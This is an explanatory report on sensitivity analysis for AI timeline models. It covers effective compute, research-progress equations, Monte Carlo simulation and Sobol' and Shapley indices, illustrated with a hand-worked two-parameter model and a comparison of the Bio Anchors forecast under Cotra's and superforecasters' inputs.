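# Sensitivity analysis for AI timeline models: how much each parameter moves the arrival date and the speed of takeoff

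## What an AI timeline model computes and why its inputs are tested

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about computing power, algorithms and research into a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, called the milestone. Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because modellers use different equations and partly because they put different numbers into them. Nobody has measured many of these numbers well. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the forecast changes when each number is varied.

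Timeline models also use different milestones. One gives the year when AI could do all the coding at an AI company, and another gives the year when it could do every cognitive task, so an arrival date means little unless the milestone is stated.

### The parts that timeline models share

Most of the models have four parts: a requirement for the milestone, growth in computing power, growth in the efficiency of algorithms, and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Modellers express the first three in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They count physical computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, a chip's basic arithmetic steps). Suppose a company trains a system with 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithms now need a quarter of the computation they needed in a base year to reach the same performance. The training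 run then counts as 4 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

These quantities grow by multiplication, so modellers measure distances in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three OOMs. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start of 2026. Their product therefore grows 13-fold, or 1.1 OOMs, a year at that point. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy from a research organisation, cites studies in which the computation needed for a fixed score halves every 9 to 16 months, which means algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Even before any extrapolation, the two sources differ by a factor of two or three on how fast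 algorithmic efficiency has grown in the recent past.

The requirement is the amount of effective compute at which AI reaches the milestone. Some modellers derive it by comparing AI with the human brain, and others by extending a trend in test scores to a level that seems sufficient. The requirement can also be a curve. METR uses an S-shaped function to relate effective compute to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, so each further gain in compute automates a bit more of the work.

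Without feedback, the forecast would be the distance to the requirement, in OOMs, divided by the OOMs gained each year. Feedback changes the yearly gain as AI automates AI research. If AI takes over half the research tasks and the people who did them move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice the human labour. METR uses this arithmetic, with a multiplier of 1/(1 − *f*) for an automated share *f*, which gives 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. The multiplier holds only if the automated tasks never become the slow step.

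Some of this is already happening. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI company Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Code is only one part of research, though, and the paper lists several things that could constrain the feedback, including limited computing power for experiments and training runs that can last three months or more.

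### The law of research progress

To turn research into efficiency, nearly all of these models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In symbols:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of the technology, *I* is research input (researchers, spending, or some blend of labour and compute), and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. It is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how much harder improvements become to find as earlier ones are made.

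*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology in general. With those values, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 68%, while doubling the level of technology divides the growth rate by more than five. Keeping the growth rate constant after technology doubles would take about nine times as many researchers.

Long-run progress depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. If research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the supply of research labour rises in proportion to efficiency, so *A* can replace *I* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues explain that progress then fades if *r* is below one, continues at the same rate if *r* equals one, and accelerates if *r*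 is above one. Published central estimates of *r* for software fall both above and below one.

The sources use φ for different quantities. In this report's notation, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses φ for 1 − β, and *GATE* uses it for β.

The exponents are hard to estimate because it is often unclear what to count. For a chess program, research input might be the handful of people who work on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. More worryingly, Erdil and colleagues observe that often no measure of input fits the data significantly better than a version with λ set to zero, in which research effort has no effect. Forecasts built on this law therefore use exponents with wide error bars.

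### Arrival date and takeoff duration

A timeline model can estimate both the arrival date, which is the year a milestone is reached, and the takeoff duration, which is the time between two milestones. A shorter duration means a faster takeoff. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson mostly measures the duration as the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. He cares about the duration partly because a fast takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger.

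An input can strongly affect one output and barely affect the other. If effective compute grows by one OOM every year, with 20% automation two OOMs away and full automation six OOMs away, then full automation arrives in six years and takeoff lasts four years.

| Change | Years to full automation | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| Both requirements one OOM higher | 7 | 4 |
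| Only the 20% requirement one OOM higher | 6 | 3 |
| Growth half as fast | 12 | 8 |

Adding feedback to the model would change these results. Davidson points out that if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a faster takeoff means a *later* arrival, because the weaker systems of the preceding years do less to speed up research. Raising only the 20% requirement would therefore also delay full automation somewhat, whereas the table shows no delay.

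An input that takes effect only after the milestone cannot change the arrival date, however strongly it affects takeoff. METR's note leaves out one such input, how well very advanced AI chooses research directions, so it forecasts arrival but not takeoff.

### From a single run to a simulation

A modeller's best guesses for the inputs are called the default values, and running the model once with them gives a headline answer. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes by default that research labour at AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. Because the true figure is uncertain, the paper also gives it a distribution, which specifies the possible values and how likely each is. This one runs from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

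The input distributions often rest on judgement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a factor for how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal reasoner to tell machine writing from human writing. Its median is 53.1, with a 70% range from 9.84 to 290, and an internal poll informed those numbers. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the most subjective input in the model.

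Monte Carlo simulation carries these distributions through to the output. A computer draws one value for every input, runs the model, records the answer and starts again. Tadepalli does this 200,000 times to test whether AI could set off a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in chips or human staff, and finds that it does in 49% of the draws. With so many draws, random error in that figure is about a tenth of a percentage point, but this measures only the precision of the calculation. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

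The result at the default values also need not be in the middle of the simulated results. Tadepalli's model includes a measure of how fast AI takes over new research tasks relative to the growth of research labour. This measure is 3.45 at the default values, but its median across the draws is 2.01. Two of the defaults used to calculate it are well above the middle of their ranges, and both raise it.

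### What a sensitivity analysis is for

A simulation like this supports two kinds of analysis that people often confuse. *BSM Sensitivity Analysis and Meta-Modeling Next Steps* (Inman and Hettinger, 2023), a briefing on a biofuels model, defines uncertainty analysis as quantifying the uncertainty in the output and sensitivity analysis as studying the relative importance of the inputs. A forecast that puts a milestone somewhere between 2029 and 2050 is uncertainty analysis. Finding that most of that spread comes from the requirement, and little from the growth of compute, would be sensitivity analysis.

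One use of the second kind is deciding what to research next. According to Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, one purpose of the method is to find the inputs for which new data would reduce uncertainty the most. In Tadepalli's paper, for example, the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The paper therefore recommends measuring that rate in frontier systems first.

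The same ranking shows which inputs have too little effect to need further attention. Inman and Hettinger screened 220 inputs, kept 35 as potentially influential, fixed the others at their defaults and ran the model again. The spread of results barely changed, apart from losing a few of the highest and lowest values.

A sensitivity analysis also lets readers who disagree with the modeller see what the model predicts under their own assumptions. In Tadepalli's simulation, the acceleration occurs in 49% of all draws, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A reader with a firm view on efficiency progress can therefore get a much better estimate than the overall 49%.

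Testing the inputs also shows whether a conclusion is robust, meaning that it survives reasonable changes in them. Tadepalli's yes-or-no answer is not robust. The acceleration requires two measures to exceed one: the measure above, for how fast AI takes over new tasks, and another for how fast it gets cheaper to run. The lower of the two is 1.07 at the default values, but its median across the draws is 0.99. The finding that the rate at which running costs fall is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, holding in 80% of the draws.

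Every such result depends on the ranges assumed for the inputs as well as on the equations. Tadepalli's least important input is growth in the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Its share rounds to zero because the assumed range is narrow and the condition that depends on this growth is usually met by a wide margin. But if time horizons stopped growing, the equations would rule out the acceleration in every draw. A wider range could therefore raise the input's rank without any change to the model.

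### Uncertain values and uncertain equations

The discussion so far covers parameter uncertainty, where the equations stay fixed and the numbers in them vary. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves, and sampling more parameter values does not reduce it.

Effective compute is itself a structural assumption, because it treats a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to ten times as many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that this equivalence relies on algorithmic progress being "scale-free", meaning equally useful in small and large training runs. If some improvements help only at large scale, no single multiplier can describe them, and testing different values of the multiplier will not correct the model.

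Omissions are harder to see. Tadepalli's equations include the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power those researchers need for experiments. Progress could not stall for lack of experimental compute in any of the 200,000 draws, and Tadepalli says the paper does not cover this case. Chan and colleagues consider such a stall possible. On the limited data available, they say, acceleration through software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unknown whether they must.

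Modellers can include some of this uncertainty in the simulation. One way is to turn a structural question into a parameter. Tadepalli, for example, varies how easily progress on one research task can make up for slow progress on another, from not at all to fairly easily. Another way is to build alternatives that users can switch on or off, as *GATE* does for investors' uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. METR instead lists its structural choices separately from its parameter values. One of those choices is that AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it, so no values of the eight parameters can produce a future in which human researchers drop out of the process entirely.

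## A two-parameter model worked by hand

The common measures of sensitivity can give conflicting results for the same parameter in the same model, and it is easy to see why in a model small enough to work by hand. The model below is invented for illustration, and its round numbers are not estimates.

Suppose that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning here AI that can do every cognitive task) needs 10 OOMs more effective compute than exists today, and that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. Over the last *F* OOMs, AI helps with research enough to make progress run *u* times as fast. The first 10 − *F* OOMs then take 10 − *F* years and the last *F* OOMs take *F*/*u* years. The arrival date, in years from now, is

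*T* = 10 − *F* + *F*/*u*

and the takeoff duration, from the start of the speed-up to AGI, is

*D* = *F*/*u*

*F* is a rough counterpart of the FLOP gap in Davidson's model. Let *F* be 2 or 6 and let *u* be 1 (no speed-up at all) or 4. Each value is equally likely, and the two parameters are independent, so knowing one tells you nothing about the other. That leaves four equally likely cases:

| *F* | *u* | Arrival *T* (years) | Takeoff *D* (years) |
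|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The mean of *T* is 8.5 years. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 3.375.

### Moving one parameter from its default

Suppose the modeller's default values are *F* = 2 and *u* = 1. Raising *F* to 6 leaves arrival at 10 years, because every OOM takes a year whether or not it falls in the final stretch, so *F* seems not to matter. If the default for *u* is 4, the same change brings arrival forward from 8.5 years to 5.5, because each of the four OOMs that move into the final stretch takes a quarter of a year instead of a full year.

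Both 0 and −3 are correct as effects at the defaults, but a reader who sees only one will form a view of *F* that depends on someone's choice of *u*.

One-at-a-time analysis also misses what happens when parameters move together. Starting from *F* = 2 and *u* = 1, raising *F* alone does not change the arrival date, and raising *u* alone makes it 1.5 years earlier. Raising both makes it 4.5 years earlier. One-at-a-time analysis does not include this combined case, which has the earliest arrival, and adding the separate effects gives a shift of only 1.5 years.

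Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain this geometrically in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. If each input's range is one side of a cube, with the defaults at the centre, moving one input at a time never reaches a corner. Every run stays inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With three inputs that ball fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only a quarter of one percent. These figures slightly overstate the problem, because an unvisited region matters only if the output does something unexpected there. One-at-a-time runs would be enough if each input had a separate effect and the effects added up, but that isn't true of the arrival formula or of any timeline model with feedback.

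Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method has an advantage, because if only one input has moved, the change in the output must come from that input. Some of the measures below lack this property.

The measured effect of a parameter also depends on how far it moves. Instead of comparing two values, modelers commonly take the derivative, the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in the input. For *u* the derivative of *T* is −*F*/*u*², which at *F* = 6 and *u* = 1 is −6 years per unit of *u*. Moving from *u* = 1 to *u* = 4 actually brings AGI 4.5 years sooner, but multiplying the derivative by 3 gives 18 years, which would put AGI eight years before the forecast begins.

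Because of errors like this, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend replacing derivatives with the difference in the model's output over a stated step. They concede that a single difference does not show the shape of the curve between its endpoints. Here, going from *u* = 1 to *u* = 2 already saves 3 of the 4.5 years.

### Averaging over the other parameter

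The average effect of *F* is the change in mean arrival time when *F* rises from 2 to 6, averaging over both values of *u*. The mean is (10 + 8.5)/2 = 9.25 years when *F* is 2 and (10 + 5.5)/2 = 7.75 years when *F* is 6, so the average effect is −1.5 years.

Calculating this number requires a distribution for *u* but no default value, so the modeller's opinion of *u* still matters. If the fourfold speed-up had a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the average effect of *F* would be −2.7 years.

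Averaging the effect of *F* over *u* gives a different result from setting *u* to its average. With *u* at its mean of 2.5, raising *F* from 2 to 6 moves arrival from 8.8 years to 6.4, an effect of −2.4. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), which describes software for computing such effects, explains that the two methods agree in a linear model with interactions, because the effect of one variable is a straight-line function of the others. Here the effect of *F* is −4 × (1 − 1/*u*), which is a straight line in 1/*u* but not in *u*, so setting 1/*u* to its mean of 0.625 gives the averaged effect, −1.5. A modeller who sets "everything else to its mean" therefore gets −2.4 if the code stores the speed-up as a multiple of speed, or −1.5 if it stores it as a fraction of the time taken.

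For takeoff, raising *F* adds 4 years at *u* = 1 and 1 year at *u* = 4, or 2.5 years on average. A larger *F* therefore brings AGI sooner but makes takeoff slower. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee of Davidson's report calls the same pattern in his model counter-intuitive and recommends pointing it out wherever it comes up. This pattern makes "aggressive" a poor label for a set of inputs, since a small *F* means a faster takeoff but a later arrival. Raising *u*, by contrast, cuts an average of 3 years from each output.

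The average also has a weakness, which is that *F* doesn't change arrival by 1.5 years in any of the four cases; the effect is either zero or three years. Scholbeck and colleagues object to single averages for this reason. They propose dividing the input space into regions where the effect is roughly constant and reporting one average for each. In this model the regions are *u* = 1 and *u* = 4.

### Interaction

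*F* and *u* interact because the effect of *F* depends on *u*. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects of *F*, −3 − 0 = −3 years. The two effects of *u* differ by the same amount, since raising *u* changes arrival by −1.5 years at *F* = 2 and by −4.5 at *F* = 6. The one-at-a-time analysis missed this interaction, so its separate changes of 0 and −1.5 years fell three years short of the joint change of −4.5.

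Such a difference is harder to interpret in data about people. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) distinguishes effect modification from causal moderation. A campaign message might anger committed partisans more than casual ones, which is effect modification, but commitment may not be the reason. Causal moderation would mean that making someone more committed changes how they respond, and researchers can rarely manipulate commitment. A modeller can set *u* to any value, so the three-year difference is causal moderation inside the model.

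### Splitting the variance

Another approach measures how much of the uncertainty in arrival comes from each parameter. If you learn *F*, your expected arrival becomes 9.25 or 7.75 years. Each is 0.75 from the overall mean, so the variance of these expectations is 0.75² = 0.5625, a sixth of the total variance of 3.375. If you learn *u*, your expected arrival becomes 10 or 7 years, and the variance is 1.5² = 2.25, two thirds of the total.

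The remaining sixth is interaction. Adding the separate average contributions of *F* and *u* to the overall mean gives predictions for the four cases, and every prediction misses by 0.75 years:

| *F*, *u* | Prediction from separate effects | Actual *T* | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 10.75 | 10 | −0.75 |
| 6, 1 | 9.25 | 10 | +0.75 |
| 2, 4 | 7.75 | 8.5 | +0.75 |
| 6, 4 | 6.25 | 5.5 | −0.75 |

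The average squared miss is again 0.5625.

The sixth of the variance that belongs to *F* alone is its first-order share. Saltelli and colleagues interpret this share as the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if you could fix the input at its true value. Because this is an average, learning the true value of *F* could still leave the forecaster less certain about arrival. Learning that *F* is 2 would cut the variance from 3.375 to 0.5625, but learning that it is 6 would raise it to 5.0625, because the speed-up then has more OOMs to act on. The mean of the two is 2.8125, a sixth below the starting variance.

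The total share of *F* is the fraction of variance that would remain, on average, if you knew every other input. If *u* is 1, arrival is 10 years whatever *F* is, so no variance remains. If *u* is 4, arrival is 8.5 or 5.5 years, with variance 2.25. The average is 1.125, a third of the original variance. This third is the sixth for *F* alone plus the sixth for the interaction. By the same reasoning, the total share of *u* is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The two total shares add up to more than one because both include the interaction.

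According to *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020), this family of measures, described by Sobol' and extended by Homma and Saltelli, is the recommended practice in sensitivity analysis. The results are simple to read when an input's two shares are close together, according to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025). The two shares for *F*, however, differ by a factor of two.

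Inman and Hettinger use the first-order share to choose what to research next and the total share to decide which inputs to fix. Using the first-order share to decide which inputs to fix can cause large errors. Suppose that *u* is either 4 or 4/7, so that AI might slow progress in the final stretch, perhaps because of new regulation. Raising *F* then makes arrival three years earlier in the first case and three years later in the second. These effects average to zero, so the first-order share of *F* is zero, even though *F* moves arrival by three years in both cases and its total share is 20%.

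Shares have no sign or units, so a share of one sixth does not show whether *F* brings AGI closer or by how many years. Squaring also exaggerates the gap between parameters, so *u* has twice the average effect of *F* but four times its first-order share. Shares also differ by output. The first-order share of *F* is 36% for takeoff duration, more than double its share for arrival.

### Correlation across runs

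Someone with only a file of simulation results could group the runs by *F* and compare their average arrival dates. The runs with *F* = 6 average 7.75 years and those with *F* = 2 average 9.25, a difference of −1.5. This difference is an association, but it equals the average effect here because *F* and *u* are independent.

People often report an association as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation with arrival is −0.41 for *F* and −0.82 for *u*. Because each parameter takes only two values, their squares equal the first-order shares, 1/6 and 2/3. With more values, the squared correlation can be smaller than the first-order share because it measures only the straight-line part of the relationship. An input that delays AGI at both extremes and hastens it in the middle could have a correlation of zero and a large first-order share.

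### The general formulas

Let *Y* = *f*(*X*, *Z*) be the output, where *X* is the parameter of interest and *Z* stands for all the others. The modeller compares *X* = *x*₁ with *X* = *x*₀, and *z*₀ is the default value of *Z*. The last column gives the results for *F* and arrival when the inputs are independent.

| Measure | Formula | *F* and *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at the defaults | *f*(*x*₁, *z*₀) − *f*(*x*₀, *z*₀) | 0 if *u* = 1; −3 if *u* = 4 |
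| Average effect | mean over *Z* of *f*(*x*₁, *Z*) − *f*(*x*₀, *Z*) | −1.5 |
| Association, as a difference | (mean of *Y* given *X* = *x*₁) − (mean of *Y* given *X* = *x*₀) | −1.5 |
| Association, as a correlation | Cov(*X*, *Y*) ÷ √(Var *X* × Var *Y*) | −0.41 |
| Interaction | (effect of *X* at *z*₁) − (effect of *X* at *z*₀) | −3 |
| First-order share | Var(mean of *Y* given *X*) ÷ Var(*Y*) | 1/6 |
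| Total share | mean of Var(*Y* given *Z*) ÷ Var(*Y*) | 1/3 |

With more than two inputs, the total share of *X* includes every interaction that involves *X*. For three inputs, *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) calculates the first input's total share by adding its own share, its interaction with each of the other two, and the interaction of all three. If the inputs are independent, the separate shares and the interaction shares add up to one.

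### When the inputs depend on each other

A modeller may have reason to think that *F* and *u* are positively correlated. For example, the kind of AI that becomes useful to researchers early may also speed them up the most. Suppose that the pairs (2, 1) and (6, 4) each have a probability of 0.4, and (6, 1) and (2, 4) each have a probability of 0.1. Each value of *F* and each value of *u* still has a probability of 0.5.

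Now 80% of the runs with *F* = 6 have the speed-up, and their average arrival is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 6.4 years. Only 20% of the runs with *F* = 2 have it, and their average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.5 = 9.7 years. The observed difference is −3.3 years, larger in magnitude than the effect of *F* at either value of *u*.

If we swap the probabilities, so that (6, 1) and (2, 4) are the common pairs, the averages become 9.1 years for *F* = 6 and 8.8 for *F* = 2, a difference of +0.3. A larger *F* now goes with *later* arrival, even though raising *F* does not delay it in any run of the model.

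The equations are the same throughout, and the average effect is still −1.5 years because it weights *u* = 1 and *u* = 4 equally at both values of *F*. The other 1.8 years of the difference, negative in one case and positive in the other, come from *u*, since sorting the runs by *F* also partly sorts them by *u*. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the estimated effect of one variable includes the effect of another that the regression leaves out.

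A parameter can be perfectly correlated with an output it does not affect. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take two inputs that are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and a model whose output is the first input. The second input therefore always matches the output. But if you set the second input by hand and let the first vary as before, the average output stays at one half.

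Janzing and colleagues write the difference in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. The mean of *Y* given *X* = *x* weights the other inputs by their distribution among cases with that *x*. The mean of *Y* given do(*X* = *x*), where someone sets *X* to *x*, weights them by their distribution across all cases. Setting *X* breaks its links with the other inputs but not their links with each other, so the average effect can be read causally within the model, but the association cannot.

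The restriction to "inside the model" matters because whether a larger *F* would bring AGI sooner in the real world depends on whether the equations are right. Janzing and colleagues stress that they, too, mean only the causal relation between a program's inputs and its output.

It also depends on *why* the inputs go together. If some third fact about AI causes both *F* and *u*, then −1.5 is the effect of *F* and the rest is confounding. But if a larger *F* itself causes a larger *u*, say because a longer final stretch gives companies time to learn how to use AI in research, then changing *F* in the world would change *u* too, and the total effect would be −3.3. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) separates this total effect from the direct effect that remains when the other variables keep their natural values. A table of joint probabilities can't show which explanation is correct. A modeller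 who believes that *F* affects *u* should write *u* as a function of *F*, so that setting *F* by hand also changes *u*.

The variance shares change as well:

| | Independent | Mostly (2, 1) and (6, 4) | Mostly (6, 1) and (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of *F* on *T* (years) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Observed difference (years) | −1.5 | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| Correlation of *F* with *T* | −0.41 | −0.78 | +0.11 |
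| First-order index of *F* | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Total index of *F* | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| First-order index of *u* | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Total index of *u* | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

In the middle column, the first-order indices add up to 1.44, so they are no longer shares of the variance, and the total index of *F* is smaller than its first-order index. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) explains that this reversal can occur because the first-order index includes what an input contributes through its dependence on other inputs, while the total index excludes it.

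One fix is the Shapley effect, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, show that these effects are never negative and always add up to one, even when inputs are dependent. With two inputs, each Shapley effect is the average of the first-order and total indices. For *F* it is 0.25 in the independent case, 0.38 in the middle column and 0.20 in the last. The drawback is that each effect combines interaction and dependence in a single number.

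Association is still the right measure for drawing inferences from new evidence, though not for finding out what the equations do with a parameter. Suppose the middle column describes your beliefs and a reliable source tells you that *F* is 6. You should now expect AGI in 6.4 years rather than 7.75, because learning *F* also tells you something about *u*. For the same reason, *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) defends the first-order index for dependent inputs, since it still identifies the input that would reduce the output's variance the most if its value were known.

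The average effect has its own problem when inputs are dependent, because it gives full weight to combinations that the modeller considers unlikely, such as *F* = 6 with *u* = 1 in the middle column. If that pair were impossible, half of the average effect would come from a comparison with a case that cannot occur. Apley is concerned with models fitted to data, which can behave erratically where they have no data. A timeline model will always return a date, but the date may be meaningless. Apley's alternative is to take small steps in *X*, average the effect of each step only over values of the other inputs that are plausible at that value of *X*, and add up the averages.

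### "Marginal" and "conditional"

The literature has names for all these quantities, but it uses two of the names in contradictory ways.

In statistics, "marginal" usually means averaged over the other variables, while in economics a marginal effect is the effect of a small change, as in marginal cost. Liu and colleagues, who use the word in the statistical sense, call it particularly ambiguous for inputs that vary continuously. The economist's marginal effect of *u* on arrival is −6 years per unit at *F* = 6 and *u* = 1. The statistician's marginal effect of raising *u* from 1 to 4, averaged over *F*, is −3 years in total. The common phrase "average marginal effect" combines both senses, since it means the effect of a small change averaged over cases.

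Even the statistical sense has two versions. Apley points out that some people use "marginal plot" for a graph of the average output among the cases at each value of *X*, because the graph ignores the other variables. Other people use it for a graph in which the analyst sets *X* and the other variables follow their marginal distribution. In the middle column above, the first graph, which shows an association, would fall from 9.7 years to 6.4, and the second, which shows an average effect, would fall from 9.25 to 7.75.

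"Conditional" has a similar problem, because it is used for two different quantities. The effect of *F* conditional on *u* = 4 is −3 years, with *u* held fixed. The conditional expectation of arrival given *F* = 6 fixes *F* and lets *u* follow its distribution given *F*, so comparing these expectations at two values of *F* gives an association.

Liu and colleagues focus on the "conditional marginal effect", which fixes one other variable and averages the effect over the rest. In their worked example, the people with a given value of the fixed variable form two equally large groups with average effects of −0.5 and 1, so the conditional marginal effect is 0.25. In a timeline model, this would mean fixing *u* at, say, 4 and averaging the effect of *F* over all the remaining parameters.

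A reader who meets either word can usually work out its meaning by checking what the other parameters do while *X* changes. For *F* going from 2 to 6, with the probabilities of the middle column, the possibilities are:

| What *u* does | Change in *T* (years) | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 0 | Conditional effect; marginal effect at a reference value |
| Stays at 4 | −3 | Conditional effect; marginal effect at a reference value |
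| Stays at its mean, 2.5 | −2.4 | Marginal effect at the mean |
| Follows its own distribution, whatever *F* is | −1.5 | Average marginal effect; difference in marginal expectations |
| Follows its distribution given *F* | −3.3 | Difference in conditional expectations; difference on a marginal plot in Apley's sense |

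## Bio Anchors: replacing one forecaster's inputs with another's

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released a draft forecast that became known as Bio Anchors, short for "biological anchors". It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning a trained model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2023 another team put a different group's forecasts into the same equations, and the median arrival date (the year by which the probability reaches 50%) moved from 2050 to about 2090. The team replaced several inputs at once, so the 40-year shift is their combined effect, and isolating the contribution of any one input takes more work.

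### How Bio Anchors produces a date

Cotra asks when a developer could afford enough computation to train such a model. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* divides this question into how much computation training would need with 2020 algorithms and how much a developer could afford in each later year.

Nobody could measure the requirement, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six estimates from it:

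| Anchor | Basis | Central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power | 10³² |
| Genome | The same, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with more training data | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with more data still | 10³⁷ |
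| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The horizon is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. At the rate people take in data, the short range ends at about 17 minutes, the medium range at 12 days and the long range at 32 years. Cotra gives the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight and reserves 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

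What a developer can afford is a product:

affordable compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

In Cotra's forecast, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the amount of computation required every 2 to 3.5 years. Both trends eventually hit limits. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and grows until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP, a cap Cotra based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that a developer could afford by that year. It is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

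Bio Anchors gives only the requirement a distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for price trends and algorithmic efficiency. Using single values also makes a variance decomposition uninformative, because it would attribute all the spread in arrival dates to the requirement, the only input that varies.

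### The superforecasters' inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) worked with the institute to derive five of Cotra's inputs from the superforecasters' median answers to three questions. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

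| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The widest gap is in spending. A cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra thought a developer could pay $100 billion by 2040. Hadshar explains that many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Cotra instead worked back from how much large companies could raise for such a project.

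| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Each superforecaster row changes all the inputs at once. The aggressive row combines low forecasts of hardware cost (the 5th percentile) with high forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress (the 95th), and the conservative row does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two rows as a 90% confidence interval, but that is right only if hardware, spending and algorithms reach their extremes together. If they were independent, all three would fall in their most favourable 5% in 1 of 8,000 cases.

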